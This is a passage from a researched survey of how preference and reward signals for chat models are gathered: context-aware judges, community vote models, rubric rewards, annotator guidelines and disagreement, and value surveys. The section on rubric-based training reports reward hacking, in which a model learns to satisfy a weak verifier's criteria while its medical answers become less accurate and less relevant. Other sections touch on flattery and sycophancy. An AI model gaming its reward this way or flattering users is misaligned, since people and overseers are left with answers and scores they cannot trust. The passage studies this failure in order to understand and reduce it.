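To measure how well models judge responses when they know the context, the team had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 examples in which the context determines which of two responses is better. In one, a user asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other covers economics. The first is better for a student finishing a project for a nutrition class, and the second is better for a student preparing for a business competition. Every context in the dataset has a counterpart that reverses the correct choice, so a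 model that ignores the context is right half the time. In a small check, people agreed with the intended choice 97% of the time when the context was a one-line criterion and 95% of the time when it was a scenario.

| Judge | No context | One-line criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
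| The same reward model, trained on such pairs | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

Training removes nearly all of the difficulty, but the test is favourable because the team deliberately made the verdicts easy once the context was known and trained the model on pairs from the same generator. On another team's dataset, built around system prompts (standing instructions that a developer gives a chat model), training raised the model's accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7%.

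Pitis and colleagues also found that judges sometimes ignored the context. They took votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chat models' answers, and told the judges to look for bad examples and rate poor responses higher. A judge that followed this instruction would disagree with most of the votes. GPT-4 Turbo still agreed with 39% of them, and the Mistral reward model agreed with 65% before training on contexts and 52% after. Developers therefore can't assume that an evaluator will apply the purpose they give it.

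Users often don't state a purpose, but an evaluator can try to guess it. For 1,000 Chatbot Arena votes, the team had GPT-4 guess a context from the prompt and the two answers. This raised the trained model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. The best of the nine judges reached 77.8% without a context and 79.3% with a guessed one. When GPT-4 also saw which answer had won, the trained model's accuracy rose to 90.9%, but a context written with that knowledge can reveal the winner. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the users' real purposes would have helped. A chat product could ask for the purpose when the request is unclear, though users would then have an extra question to answer. The team didn't test this.

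### Learning what a community rewards

Where a text appears can also indicate what people want from it. Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *PrefPalette*, trained a model to predict which of two comments received more net votes in each of 45 Reddit communities. They also wanted to see which qualities each community rewards.

They chose 19 attributes. Nine concern manner, such as formality, humour and empathy, and ten are values from a psychological theory by Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition and achievement. For each attribute, a large language model rewrote comments to express it to different degrees while keeping their meaning. A small model then learned to tell which version had more of the attribute, using the Bradley–Terry loss that reward models use for preferences.

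The preference model combines its own representation of a comment with those of the 19 small models. It weights each attribute according to the post and the comment, and the weights add up to one. The team withheld the attribute information increasingly often during training so that the finished model could work without it.

PrefPalette predicted the winning comment 84.9% of the time, compared with 57.9% for GPT-4o. The paper's headline improvement of 46.6% is the relative difference between these figures. But the team only prompted GPT-4o, whereas it trained PrefPalette on up to 100,000 pairs from each community. An earlier method trained on the same kind of votes reached 83.7%, as did PrefPalette's own design without the attributes. Most of the advantage over GPT-4o therefore comes from training on the votes, and the attributes add only about one percentage point.

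The learned standard also dates quickly. The model trained on votes from 2022, and its accuracy on comments from January 2023 was 69.3%.

The attribute weights look plausible. Verbosity has a high weight in r/AskHistorians, where members expect thorough answers, and supportiveness has a high weight in a forum for people raised by narcissistic parents. But the tendencies are weak. The correlation between verbosity and votes was 0.12 in r/AskHistorians and −0.06 in a forum for animated images. The paper's explanation of individual predictions is also unconvincing. It attributes a correct prediction in r/confession to empathy and supportiveness, yet the three highest scores it lists for that example are for stimulation, directness and hedonism.

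Assuming that a person shares their community's taste can turn into stereotyping. Language models readily stereotype when a prompt assigns them a social identity. *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2025) cites two examples. In work by Haxvig and colleagues, such models repeatedly gave women creative jobs such as illustrator. In work by Liu and colleagues, models fell back on stereotypical opinions when a persona combined traits that don't usually go together.

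PrefPalette has the advantage of learning from a community's actual votes rather than from a language model's assumptions about the group. But it still applies the group's average taste to each member, so the problem of the 60/40 split recurs within every community. Li and colleagues add that the votes may reflect stereotypes and that a system built on them could reinforce echo chambers. They suggest filtering out harmful preferences but did not test whether this works.

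### Turning a rubric into a reward

A rubric supplies the standard directly. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. Each criterion is a yes-or-no check, as in a checklist, and carries a weight. With w for a criterion's weight, and c equal to 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not, the reward is:

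reward = Σ (w × c) / Σ w

The team gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls, which describe errors, had a weight of 0.9, and a response earned credit for avoiding them. The table applies these weights to an invented rubric for summarising an eviction letter.

| Criterion | Weight | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the date by which the tenant must leave | 1.0 | yes | yes |
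| Explains what happens to the deposit | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Mentions where the tenant can get advice | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Avoids inventing terms that are not in the letter | 0.9 | no | yes |
| Reward | | 2.0 / 2.9 = 0.69 | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 |

Summary A scores higher even though it invents a term, because two useful additions outweigh the error. A developer can change the weights or the rule for combining them. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for questions about images, cancels all credit from the other criteria when a pitfall is confirmed. Under that rule, summary A would get no credit, and summary B would get 1.0 / 2.0, or 0.5, because the method calculates partial credit from the positive criteria alone.

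Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the whole rubric to a language model and asking for one score from 1 to 10, which avoids setting the weights by hand. This method worked best overall. For each question, the chat model wrote 16 responses, GPT-4o-mini scored them, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

The main test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. In one experiment, the team trained on 3,500 of these conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

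| How the judge scored responses during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Without a rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| With a machine-written rubric | 32.0% |
| With a rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| With a machine-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Adding a rubric improved the score by about eight percentage points, but showing the judge a good answer improved it by about as much. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpasses scoring against a reference answer. This overstates the difference, which was 0.3 points. The best machine-written rubrics did about as well as the human-written ones, but they were based on reference answers that already contained much of the standard.

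HealthBench also scores answers by rubric, and GPT-4o-mini did the scoring in both training and the main test. A model could therefore get a good result by learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly, without giving better medical answers. The team's multiple-choice science test is a more independent check. Rubric training improved accuracy on that test by up to 7% in relative terms over training on plain scores.

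### Constitutions and behaviour specifications

Writing a rubric for every prompt takes work, so developers also use general principles. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces rubric rewards to Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022 that guides training with one fixed set of principles for all tasks. A language model gives the feedback by picking whichever of two responses better fits a principle, such as a request to choose the less harmful one. A developer can use a behaviour specification, a longer document about how a chat model should act, as a training standard in the same way.

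A constitution works like a rubric whose criteria apply to every case, so the judge has to work out what they mean in each one. Gunjal and colleagues found that a simple version, a fixed list with entries such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question. They attribute this to the list missing what particular questions required. But their list was much cruder than a constitution and gave every criterion equal weight.

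Pitis and colleagues found some benefit from guidance at an intermediate level. They wrote one context for each category of comparison in two existing tests, much as a developer might write one system prompt for a product. With these contexts, their trained reward model's accuracy rose from 83.8% to 87.1% on RewardBench, which has 2,985 comparisons. On a set of 222 comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it rose from 88.7% to 91.9%, a difference of about seven comparisons.

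General principles describe what all good responses have in common better than they describe what makes a particular one good. For example, a judge can't tell from a principle of kindness whether a given widow would welcome a mention of heaven.

### Meeting the criteria and writing a worse answer

Mahmoud and colleagues examined what happens when training strongly optimizes a model for rubric scores. They trained a chat model on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the model that marks each criterion as met or unmet. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the verifier's marks.

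At regular intervals, the team took the criteria that the verifier had newly judged the chat model to satisfy, and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three checkers rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it did not rise, staying between 15% and 28%. Both verifiers made similar kinds of mistakes. They might accept a response that met only half of a two-part criterion, give credit for a claim that was not in the response, or accept a passage on the right topic that didn't make the required point.

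A developer can limit this damage by stopping training in time. The team had the chat model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it in the prompt. With the weak verifier, the difference stopped shrinking at about the point where the scores given by the stronger models peaked, while the weak verifier's scores kept rising. This test needs no outside judge, but it measures only whether the model is learning to follow the rubric, not whether following it produces good answers.

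The team compared medical answers from the chat model before and after training with the better verifier. The three stronger models favoured the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but favoured the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained version's ratings were 1.07 points higher for completeness, but lower by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

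The content of the rubrics probably explains this. Criteria that reward a response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. People can list what a good answer should contain much more easily than every way it could mislead or bore a reader. After training, the chat model met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of the others. It wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were wrong.

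These results are limited because models made all the judgements and the team trained each configuration only once. The judges without a rubric also had biases, so one could argue that they favoured shorter answers and that the rubric correctly required more content. The loss of factual correctness is harder to dismiss, because a medical answer with more false statements is worse by almost any standard.

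Several teams have proposed ways to reduce the verifier's mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a system in which a program checks criteria with a definite answer, such as a required time, and a language model judges only the rest. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that combining verifiable rewards for questions with known answers and rubric rewards for open-ended ones has worked better than using either alone. These methods should help, but they can't account for criteria missing from the rubric.

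Adding more criteria about what to avoid would address the gap more directly. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this but did not test it, and the earlier evidence isn't encouraging. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfalls from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect the machine-written pitfalls were too vague to catch the chat model's actual errors. Useful criteria are probably even harder to write for eulogies or stories, since the written criteria in the previous section failed to capture much of readers' preferences among stories.

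### Fitting the judge to one person

A reward model can also judge responses by one person's tastes. Pitis and colleagues invented five people with different tastes and had GPT-4 Turbo choose between responses as each of them would. GPT-4 Turbo then read a few of each person's choices and wrote a profile, which the reward model used to predict that person's other choices. The table shows the reward model's average accuracy over the five people.

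| What the reward model had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No profile | 52.8% |
| A profile inferred from 2 choices | 63.7% |
| A profile inferred from 8 choices | 69.6% |
| A profile inferred from 32 choices | 76.2% |
| The original profile | 80.3% |

People whose tastes opposed the default benefited most. Without a profile, the reward model was right about one such person only 31.3% of the time, so it usually favoured the response they would reject. After 32 choices, its accuracy rose to 76.4%. For another person, the same number of choices raised accuracy only from 53.0% to 60.5%.

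These invented people were probably more consistent than real ones, and the same language model made their choices and inferred their tastes from them. So the results show that a few choices can reveal a simple, stable taste, but they don't show that real users have such a taste. Li and colleagues note that two other personalised methods, by Jang and colleagues and by Poddar and colleagues, were also evaluated on small synthetic datasets.

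Rahman and Desai studied real users, but varied the chatbot's manner instead of training a reward model. They recruited 150 American adults to spend up to ten minutes planning a day in New York with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The prompt set five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability) to low for a third of the participants, medium for another third and high for the rest. According to the news site Infobae, when asked about cultural activities, the low version gave a plain list, the medium version added some context, and the high version enthused about a cultural playground.

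Participants rated the medium version above the low one on all six measures: intelligence, enjoyment, human-likeness, trust, likeability and intention to use it. They also rated it above the high version on all six, but clearly so only on intelligence and likeability. The other four differences could have been due to chance, so the abstract's claim that the medium version significantly outperformed both extremes is too strong for those measures.

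The experiment supports a moderate default better than it supports matching a chatbot to each user, although the study also became known for finding that people prefer chatbots that resemble them. People whose own traits were closer to the chatbot's gave higher ratings, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.30. But few people are extreme on all five traits, so the medium chatbot resembled most participants more closely than the others did. People may have liked it because it was moderate, whatever their own personality. Once Rahman and Desai accounted for which version each person had used, similarity explained at most another 2.5% of the variation in any rating, and only the result for trust was near the usual threshold for significance.

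Personalisation carries a further risk, because a person may consistently choose answers that flatter them. In the earlier test of sycophancy, people chose the agreeable answer about half the time. If some users nearly always choose it and others rarely do, a shared reward model would learn no strong preference either way, while a personalised one would learn to score flattery highly for the users who choose it. Gârbacea proposes letting tone and length vary between users but holding accuracy fixed. A developer could try this by giving a reward model both a personal profile and a shared criterion for accuracy, but none of these experiments tested whether the criterion would override the profile when the two conflict.

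Tone can affect trust even if the facts stay the same. According to Infobae, Rahman said that an assistant's personality shapes how much people trust it even when they don't notice, and Desai said that this leaves room for manipulation. Participants in their study rated the chatbot, but nobody checked the quality of its itineraries. The medium version got the highest average trust rating, but 41 of its 50 users finished all the planning steps in time, compared with 44 for the low version and 45 for the high one. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the most trusted version was also the most useful.

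## Who rates the texts and what they are told to reward

Companies that train chat models usually give their annotators written instructions. The companies also decide whom to hire, what to pay and how to handle disagreements among annotators. OpenAI and Anthropic published a good deal about these decisions in 2022. Developers have published much less since, so most of what outsiders know about current practice comes from leaked documents and interviews with the workers.

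### The people who trained InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and could recognise harmful text. They screened candidates by having them flag sensitive passages, rank model outputs and write answers to delicate requests. The researchers favoured candidates whose flags and rankings matched their own, so the data partly reflected OpenAI's own standards.

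Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary survey about their backgrounds. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of those who gave a nationality, and Americans made up 17%. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points, and the contractors who didn't answer may have had different backgrounds.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the groups they were trained on and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. Preferences learned from some annotators therefore applied fairly well to the others, which is a reason not to infer that InstructGPT learned Filipino or Bangladeshi tastes. But all five groups worked for the same company and followed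 the same instructions, so the test can't show how well these preferences match those of people outside that workforce.

### Rules that come before taste

OpenAI's instructions ruled out some answers regardless of annotators' own taste. A helpful answer had to use clear language, avoid rambling, and not assume that "football" meant the American game. A summary could use only details from the source text. In borderline cases, annotators had to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This test suits practical requests, such as asking for a refund, better than requests for poetry.

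OpenAI told contractors to reward admissions of uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this partly explained why InstructGPT hedged when answering simple questions. The rule against rambling had less effect, since heavily optimised versions of the model still wrote very long answers.

Early in the project, OpenAI asked contractors to mark whether an output was potentially harmful, but this required too much guesswork about how someone would use the text. The team replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. Contractors can answer these from the text alone, but the questions cover only some of the ways a text can do harm.

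The priorities also changed between training and testing. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, the contractors producing training data put helpfulness to that user first. In the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what the researchers really cared about. The reward model therefore learned different priorities from those used to judge the finished chat model. Ouyang and colleagues explained that putting harmlessness first during training would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse, which they left to later work.

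Anthropic gave its crowdworkers more freedom, mostly letting them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant (Bai et al., 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The team selected workers by reading samples of their conversations with the model, not by measuring how often they agreed with its researchers. It expected people who wrote well to judge well too. Researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons.

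That is lower than the 73% agreement among OpenAI's contractors, but OpenAI compared contractors with one another, while Anthropic compared crowdworkers with researchers, and the texts were different too. Looser instructions may have lowered agreement at Anthropic, but these figures can't show that they did.

### What developers stopped publishing

*Position* (Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025), a paper on disagreement among annotators, reports that after 2022 the developers of major models virtually stopped describing their annotators' backgrounds or training. It attributes this finding to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Chalkidis's survey of the documentation developers released with their models. For OpenAI, this documentation runs from the InstructGPT paper to the material published with GPT-5 in August 2025. Chalkidis treats the selection and preparation of annotators as a separate step,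 which makes its absence from later documentation easy to see.

Developers may still choose and train annotators carefully without writing about it. But outsiders can no longer check whether a company's annotators resemble its users, or whether different people following its instructions would make the same choices.

Academic practice has moved partly in the other direction. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) compares annotation work in language-processing research from 2018–2021 with work from 2022–2025. The share that reported the total number of annotators rose from 49.5% to 68.4%, but the share that reported how many people judged each item fell from 68.9% to 63.2%. Nearly all of this work also reported how far the annotators agreed, which suggests that the researchers documented their annotation more carefully than average.

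In the same comparison, the share of work that used crowdsourced annotators fell from 46.7% in the earlier group to 25.0% in the later one. Commercial recruitment is harder to count, but some cases are public. Smith (2025) describes in *Fortune* contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots and found the work through the platforms Alignerr and Scale AI's Outlier. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes Khaleda Khan, who looked for an entry-level media job in Canada for four to five months before she joined xAI to train its chatbot, Grok. Her brother had sent her a posting that matched her writing, research and language skills. A trained journalist may judge prose differently from a crowdworker, but these few cases can't show how common such recruits are.

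### How contractors rate ChatGPT's answers

The most detailed recent account of a company's instructions comes from a leak. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, published by the news site 404 Media in September, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and judge the chatbot's replies. His evidence included instruction guides, messages between workers, real prompts and an interview with someone who works on them.

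A contractor reads a user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation, and summarises what the user seems to want. Clubic's *Oui, il y a vraiment des humains chez OpenAI* reports that the contractor then compares four responses and identifies at least three points on which they follow or depart from the behaviour OpenAI wants. The contractor scores each response from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and explains the choice in writing. The scores can be turned into comparisons, except where responses tie. The written reasons could also help OpenAI tell whether a response scored low for a false claim or for a cold tone.

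Some prompts come with a summary of what the user has previously asked ChatGPT to do and where the user may live. The summary gives contractors some context that ordinary comparisons lack, but not necessarily the purpose of the current request. They still have to infer, for example, whether someone who asks about vaccines wants to skim the answer or study it.

One guide that Cox quotes describes an excellent response as helpful and accurate, with a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports that contractors also check for "AI-speak", patronising language, too many emojis and flattery. ChatGPT is allowed to say that it found information, but it must not claim to have a chef's experience or tell a user that it knows what something is like.

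These rules address several faults that earlier experiments found, including sycophancy. But a good rule for one kind of text can be wrong for another. A chatbot that tells a widow it knows what bereavement is like makes a false claim. If her friend, who has also lost a husband, asks ChatGPT to draft a condolence note, the same sentence may be true and welcome. A contractor who applied the rule to every sentence in a response, including a draft in someone else's voice, would mark down the better note.

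Accuracy counts for less in the scoring than the guide's description of an excellent response suggests. Tom's Hardware reports that contractors flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy, and infers that other teams probably grade it. Clubic reports that the contractors take extra care with medical, legal and financial answers that give no sources. An answer could therefore score well for its style and apparent helpfulness while containing an error that a layperson wouldn't notice.

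One contractor in North America reported earning more than $50 an hour, which Clubic says is more than others earn for data annotation or content moderation. The recruitment firm Crossing Hurdles finds the workers, and Mercor, which supplies people to train AI systems, pays them. According to Tom's Hardware, one worker complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves.

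Changing guidelines can make consistent annotators look inconsistent. Suppose contractors compare two replies, one warmer and the other plainer. They are told to choose the warmer one in March and the plainer one in April, and they follow both instructions perfectly. If OpenAI combined the two months' data without recording the change, the labels would be evenly split, and a reward model would learn that the replies were equally good. Siththaranjan and colleagues would call the instruction hidden context.

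OpenAI told 404 Media that it tries to remove personal information with a model called Privacy Filter before contractors see a conversation, and acknowledged that some details can get through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, but pointed to a help page after the article appeared. Tom's Hardware found that this notice was at least two years old. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

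### When annotators don't follow the instructions

Instructions can shape the data only if annotators follow them. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that companies working for OpenAI had dismissed contractors who used AI to do their rating. He spoke to three people on various OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand contractors. One of the three had used AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Another said that people were dismissed for it "all the time". Mercor told Cox that it forbids the practice and removes anyone it catches.

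Other contractors look for raters who cheat by using language models, checking for repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and work finished suspiciously fast. Under their guide, they may not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, or explain their suspicions, because that would teach people what to hide. These checks work better on written explanations than on scores, because a 5 chosen by a language model looks the same as a 5 chosen by a person. Some of what a developer counts as human feedback may therefore be unlabelled AI feedback, though Cox's interviews don't show how much.

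A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, described choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst. The effect on a reward model depends on how many people do this. Suppose 80% of attentive annotators prefer response A. If a tenth of all annotators click at random, A's share of the vote falls to 77%. If a tenth deliberately choose the response they think is worse, it falls to 74%. A still gets the higher score, but by a smaller margin. Annotators who deliberately choose the worse response would have to outnumber everyone else to reverse the result. But if the developer collects only one judgement per pair, one such annotator can reverse the result for that pair.

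*PrivacyAlign* (2026) describes a dataset of judgements about whether AI agents reveal private information. Annotators recruited through the platform Prolific studied guidelines and a practice example, then judged six items at a time. They committed to an answer before seeing an AI-written comparison of each item's two responses, and could then revise their answer. The team collected at least two judgements for each training item and three for each test item, and sought more when there was no clear majority.

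A language model flagged vague explanations, and the team checked annotators whose explanations were flagged often. If the team confirmed that someone's work was poor, it removed all of that person's judgements. It also removed rushed work and, after a manual check, answers marked "unsure".

These checks suit privacy, where an annotator can point to the detail that should have stayed private. They would be riskier for poems or condolence notes, because requiring specific explanations would exclude annotators who recognise the better text but can't say why. Dropping "unsure" answers also discards evidence that two responses may be equally good.

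### What disagreement can mean

Even careful annotators often disagree. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another in about 73% of comparisons. A separate group, which OpenAI hired only for evaluation and did not screen, agreed in 77%. Annotators evidently don't need to be screened for sensitivity to agree this often, and they can agree without having noticed everything that mattered.

Very different patterns of opinion can produce the same rate. If 84% of annotators preferred the same response in every pair, two annotators chosen at random would agree 73% of the time:

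0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73

They would also agree 73% of the time if everyone made the same choice in 46% of pairs and opinion split evenly in the other 54%:

0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73

The first pattern could come from occasional mistakes about texts that differ clearly in quality. The second would mean that more than half of the pairs have no generally preferred response. A developer needs several judgements of each pair to tell these patterns apart. Xu and colleagues note that major public preference datasets, including those from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022, record either one annotator's choice or a single combined label.

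Xu and colleagues distinguish errors from "human label variation", which is disagreement that comes from real ambiguity or differences between people. Better training and design can reduce errors caused by misread instructions or a confusing interface, but they can't remove disagreements over purpose or values, such as the one about mentioning heaven to a widow. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that errors and real variation are still hard to tell apart in practice.

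Zhang and colleagues studied why annotators disagreed in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They traced most of the disagreement to factors such as unspecified details in the request and differences in response style. According to Xu and colleagues' summary of the results, annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and fewer than a quarter of these cases were pure error. So over a fifth of all examples involved disagreement that better training would probably not remove, though some of it might disappear if annotators knew what the user wanted.

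HelpSteer2 originally included only the average of several annotators' scores, but its creators later released the individual scores. Researchers can now see whether an average of 3 means that annotators generally agreed on 3 or that some gave 1s and others gave 5s. Xu and colleagues want other developers to release individual scores too. They also want developers to choose annotators as survey researchers would, by first defining the population and then setting quotas for groups within it.

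### Fatigue and strain

An annotator's judgement can also change during a shift. A tired annotator may click carelessly, but these mistakes partly cancel out over many comparisons. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) is instead about the possibility that long periods of stressful work push many annotators' preferences in the same direction.

In their model, an annotator's state affects how much each response appeals to them, and the reward model learns from the average over all states. Suppose that an upset user asks for advice, and the annotators compare a plain answer with one that begins with intense sympathy. Rested annotators choose the sympathetic answer 40% of the time and strained ones 70% of the time. If half of the judgements come from strained annotators, the sympathetic answer gets:

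0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 70% = 55%

The sympathetic answer now wins 55% of comparisons, although rested annotators prefer the plain one. Collecting more judgements under the same conditions would only measure that rate more precisely. Optimisation can enlarge this advantage. With β at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the optimal policy would give the sympathetic answer about 88% of the time.

Shared conditions would also make a dataset less informative than the same number of independent judgements. If every two judgements in a set of 1,000 had a correlation of 0.01, their average would be about as precise as the average of 91 independent judgements. Measuring agreement between annotators might not reveal the problem, because annotators under the same strain may agree with one another.

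The calculation is sound if its assumptions hold, but nobody has shown that strain changes preferences in this way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the idea as a hypothesis, with five predictions and a plan for a pilot study. Earlier research supports some of the steps, showing that annotators' beliefs and identities affect how they label toxic language and that optimisation can amplify errors in a reward model. But most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from ranking answers. The proposal includes an audit of publicly available models, but testing some of its predictions requires data that only developers hold, such as what an annotator had been reading and for how long.

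### From instructions to a model's behaviour

Hiring records and instructions to raters are good evidence of what a company wanted. If OpenAI's contractors must mark down emojis and flattery, OpenAI has tried to reduce them. These records are weaker evidence of why a finished model writes as it does, because training also uses other feedback, in unknown proportions.

These sources can also work against one another. Users haven't read the rule against flattery, so when they vote for the more flattering of two answers, they may restore what contractors were told to remove. AI feedback can apply a company's written rules to far more responses than contractors could read, but it adds the judging model's biases, such as the preference for agreeable answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues found. A company can also change a chatbot's style without feedback, through its system prompt.

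A developer could separate the annotators' influence from that of the instructions by having two groups judge the same responses under the same instructions, then having one group judge them again under different instructions. The developer would then train a chat model on each of the three sets of judgements and compare the models. InstructGPT's five-group test covered only part of this, because it compared reward models rather than chat models and did not vary the instructions.

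## Surveys that compare people's preferences with what models write

Annotators who follow a company's guide mostly apply the company's standard. To learn what people themselves prefer, researchers have to leave out the guide and record who made each choice. Several teams have done this, and some have compared the results with what chat models write or with a company's rules for its models.

### Linking each rating to a person

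For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking people born in 75 countries. Each participant filled in a survey about their background, their values and the behaviour they wanted from a chat model. They then held up to six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". The researchers did not define a good answer. They told the models to write no more than 50 words to reduce the influence of length on the ratings.

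In the survey, participants rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They agreed much less about whether a model should reflect their own values, with scores that averaged 54 but varied widely. Participants' importance scores were only weakly correlated with the reasons they later gave for preferring particular answers, though the design of the task may partly explain this.

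The ranking of the 21 models depended on who was rating. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because random samples of 100 people were too noisy to separate the ten best models clearly. But people also preferred different answers within groups that had asked nearly the same question. In one such group, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists.

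Kirk and colleagues then tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew 100 people from the US sample, picked the model those people rated highest, and measured how well it suited others. Groups of men tended to pick models that suited the whole sample less well than a representative group's picks did. Groups of white participants picked models that did better for the population as a whole than a representative group's picks, but worse for non-white participants.

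When the most popular model in the United States appeared with three others picked at random, participants chose it 45% of the time, well above the 25% expected from random choice. But more often than not they preferred one of the others. This supports the team's conclusion that developers shouldn't expect a single model to satisfy everyone. It doesn't show that most people would be better off with another model, since someone can like a model in general and still prefer another's answer to one question.

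### Everyday requests in five countries

A preference can show up in data like these only if some answer expresses it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' answers vary enough to express people's different preferences. Most of this team works at Meta, and it is not the team that studied disagreement in HelpSteer2. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the study, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. It matched each sample to the country's population by age, gender, education and region, and also by race in the United States.

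The team described people's values using two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey:

- Traditional versus secular-rational values: traditional values emphasise religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride. Secular-rational values give more weight to reason, individual choice and social change.
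- Survival versus self-expression values: survival values put economic and physical security first and tend to go with low trust and tolerance. Self-expression values emphasise personal autonomy, diversity, environmental protection and a say in political and economic decisions.

A devout environmentalist might therefore be traditional on the first dimension and lean towards self-expression on the second.

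The 60 prompts were everyday requests, such as help with a funny wedding toast or tips for overcoming stage fright. For each one, the team had Meta's Llama 3.3 write short answers that expressed different values, then selected one for each end of a dimension and one balanced between them. The fourth option was Llama's ordinary answer. Each participant saw 20 of the prompts in a local language and chose one of the four answers to each. About 70% of the prompts tested the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, and the rest dealt with gender roles or with individualism and collectivism.

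A secular-rational or self-expression choice counted as 1, a balanced choice as 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice as 0. Each person's score on each dimension was the average of these values. Scores varied widely within every country but little between countries. The team suggests that countries differed little because the prompts were ordinary, whereas the World Values Survey asks about matters such as God and abortion.

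The 21 models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then answered the same prompts in their own way. GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one and scored it 1, 0.5 or 0. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side.

### Where the 41% comes from

Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers matched only 41% of human preference scores. They counted a person as a match if the person's score on each of the two dimensions was at least as high as the lowest model score on that dimension. If the lowest model scores were 0.55 and 0.60, for example, a person with 0.70 and 0.65 would match, but a person with 0.70 and 0.50 would not. The figure doesn't measure how often people would choose a model's answer.

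People chose Llama's default answer quite often. Americans picked it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. The team left these choices out of its main analysis because the default usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, so including it would have given those values two of the four options. That is a good reason, but leaving them out also removes the clearest sign that many people were content with what a model normally writes. With the default included, scores shifted towards self-expression, but a substantial share of people in every country stayed on the survival side.

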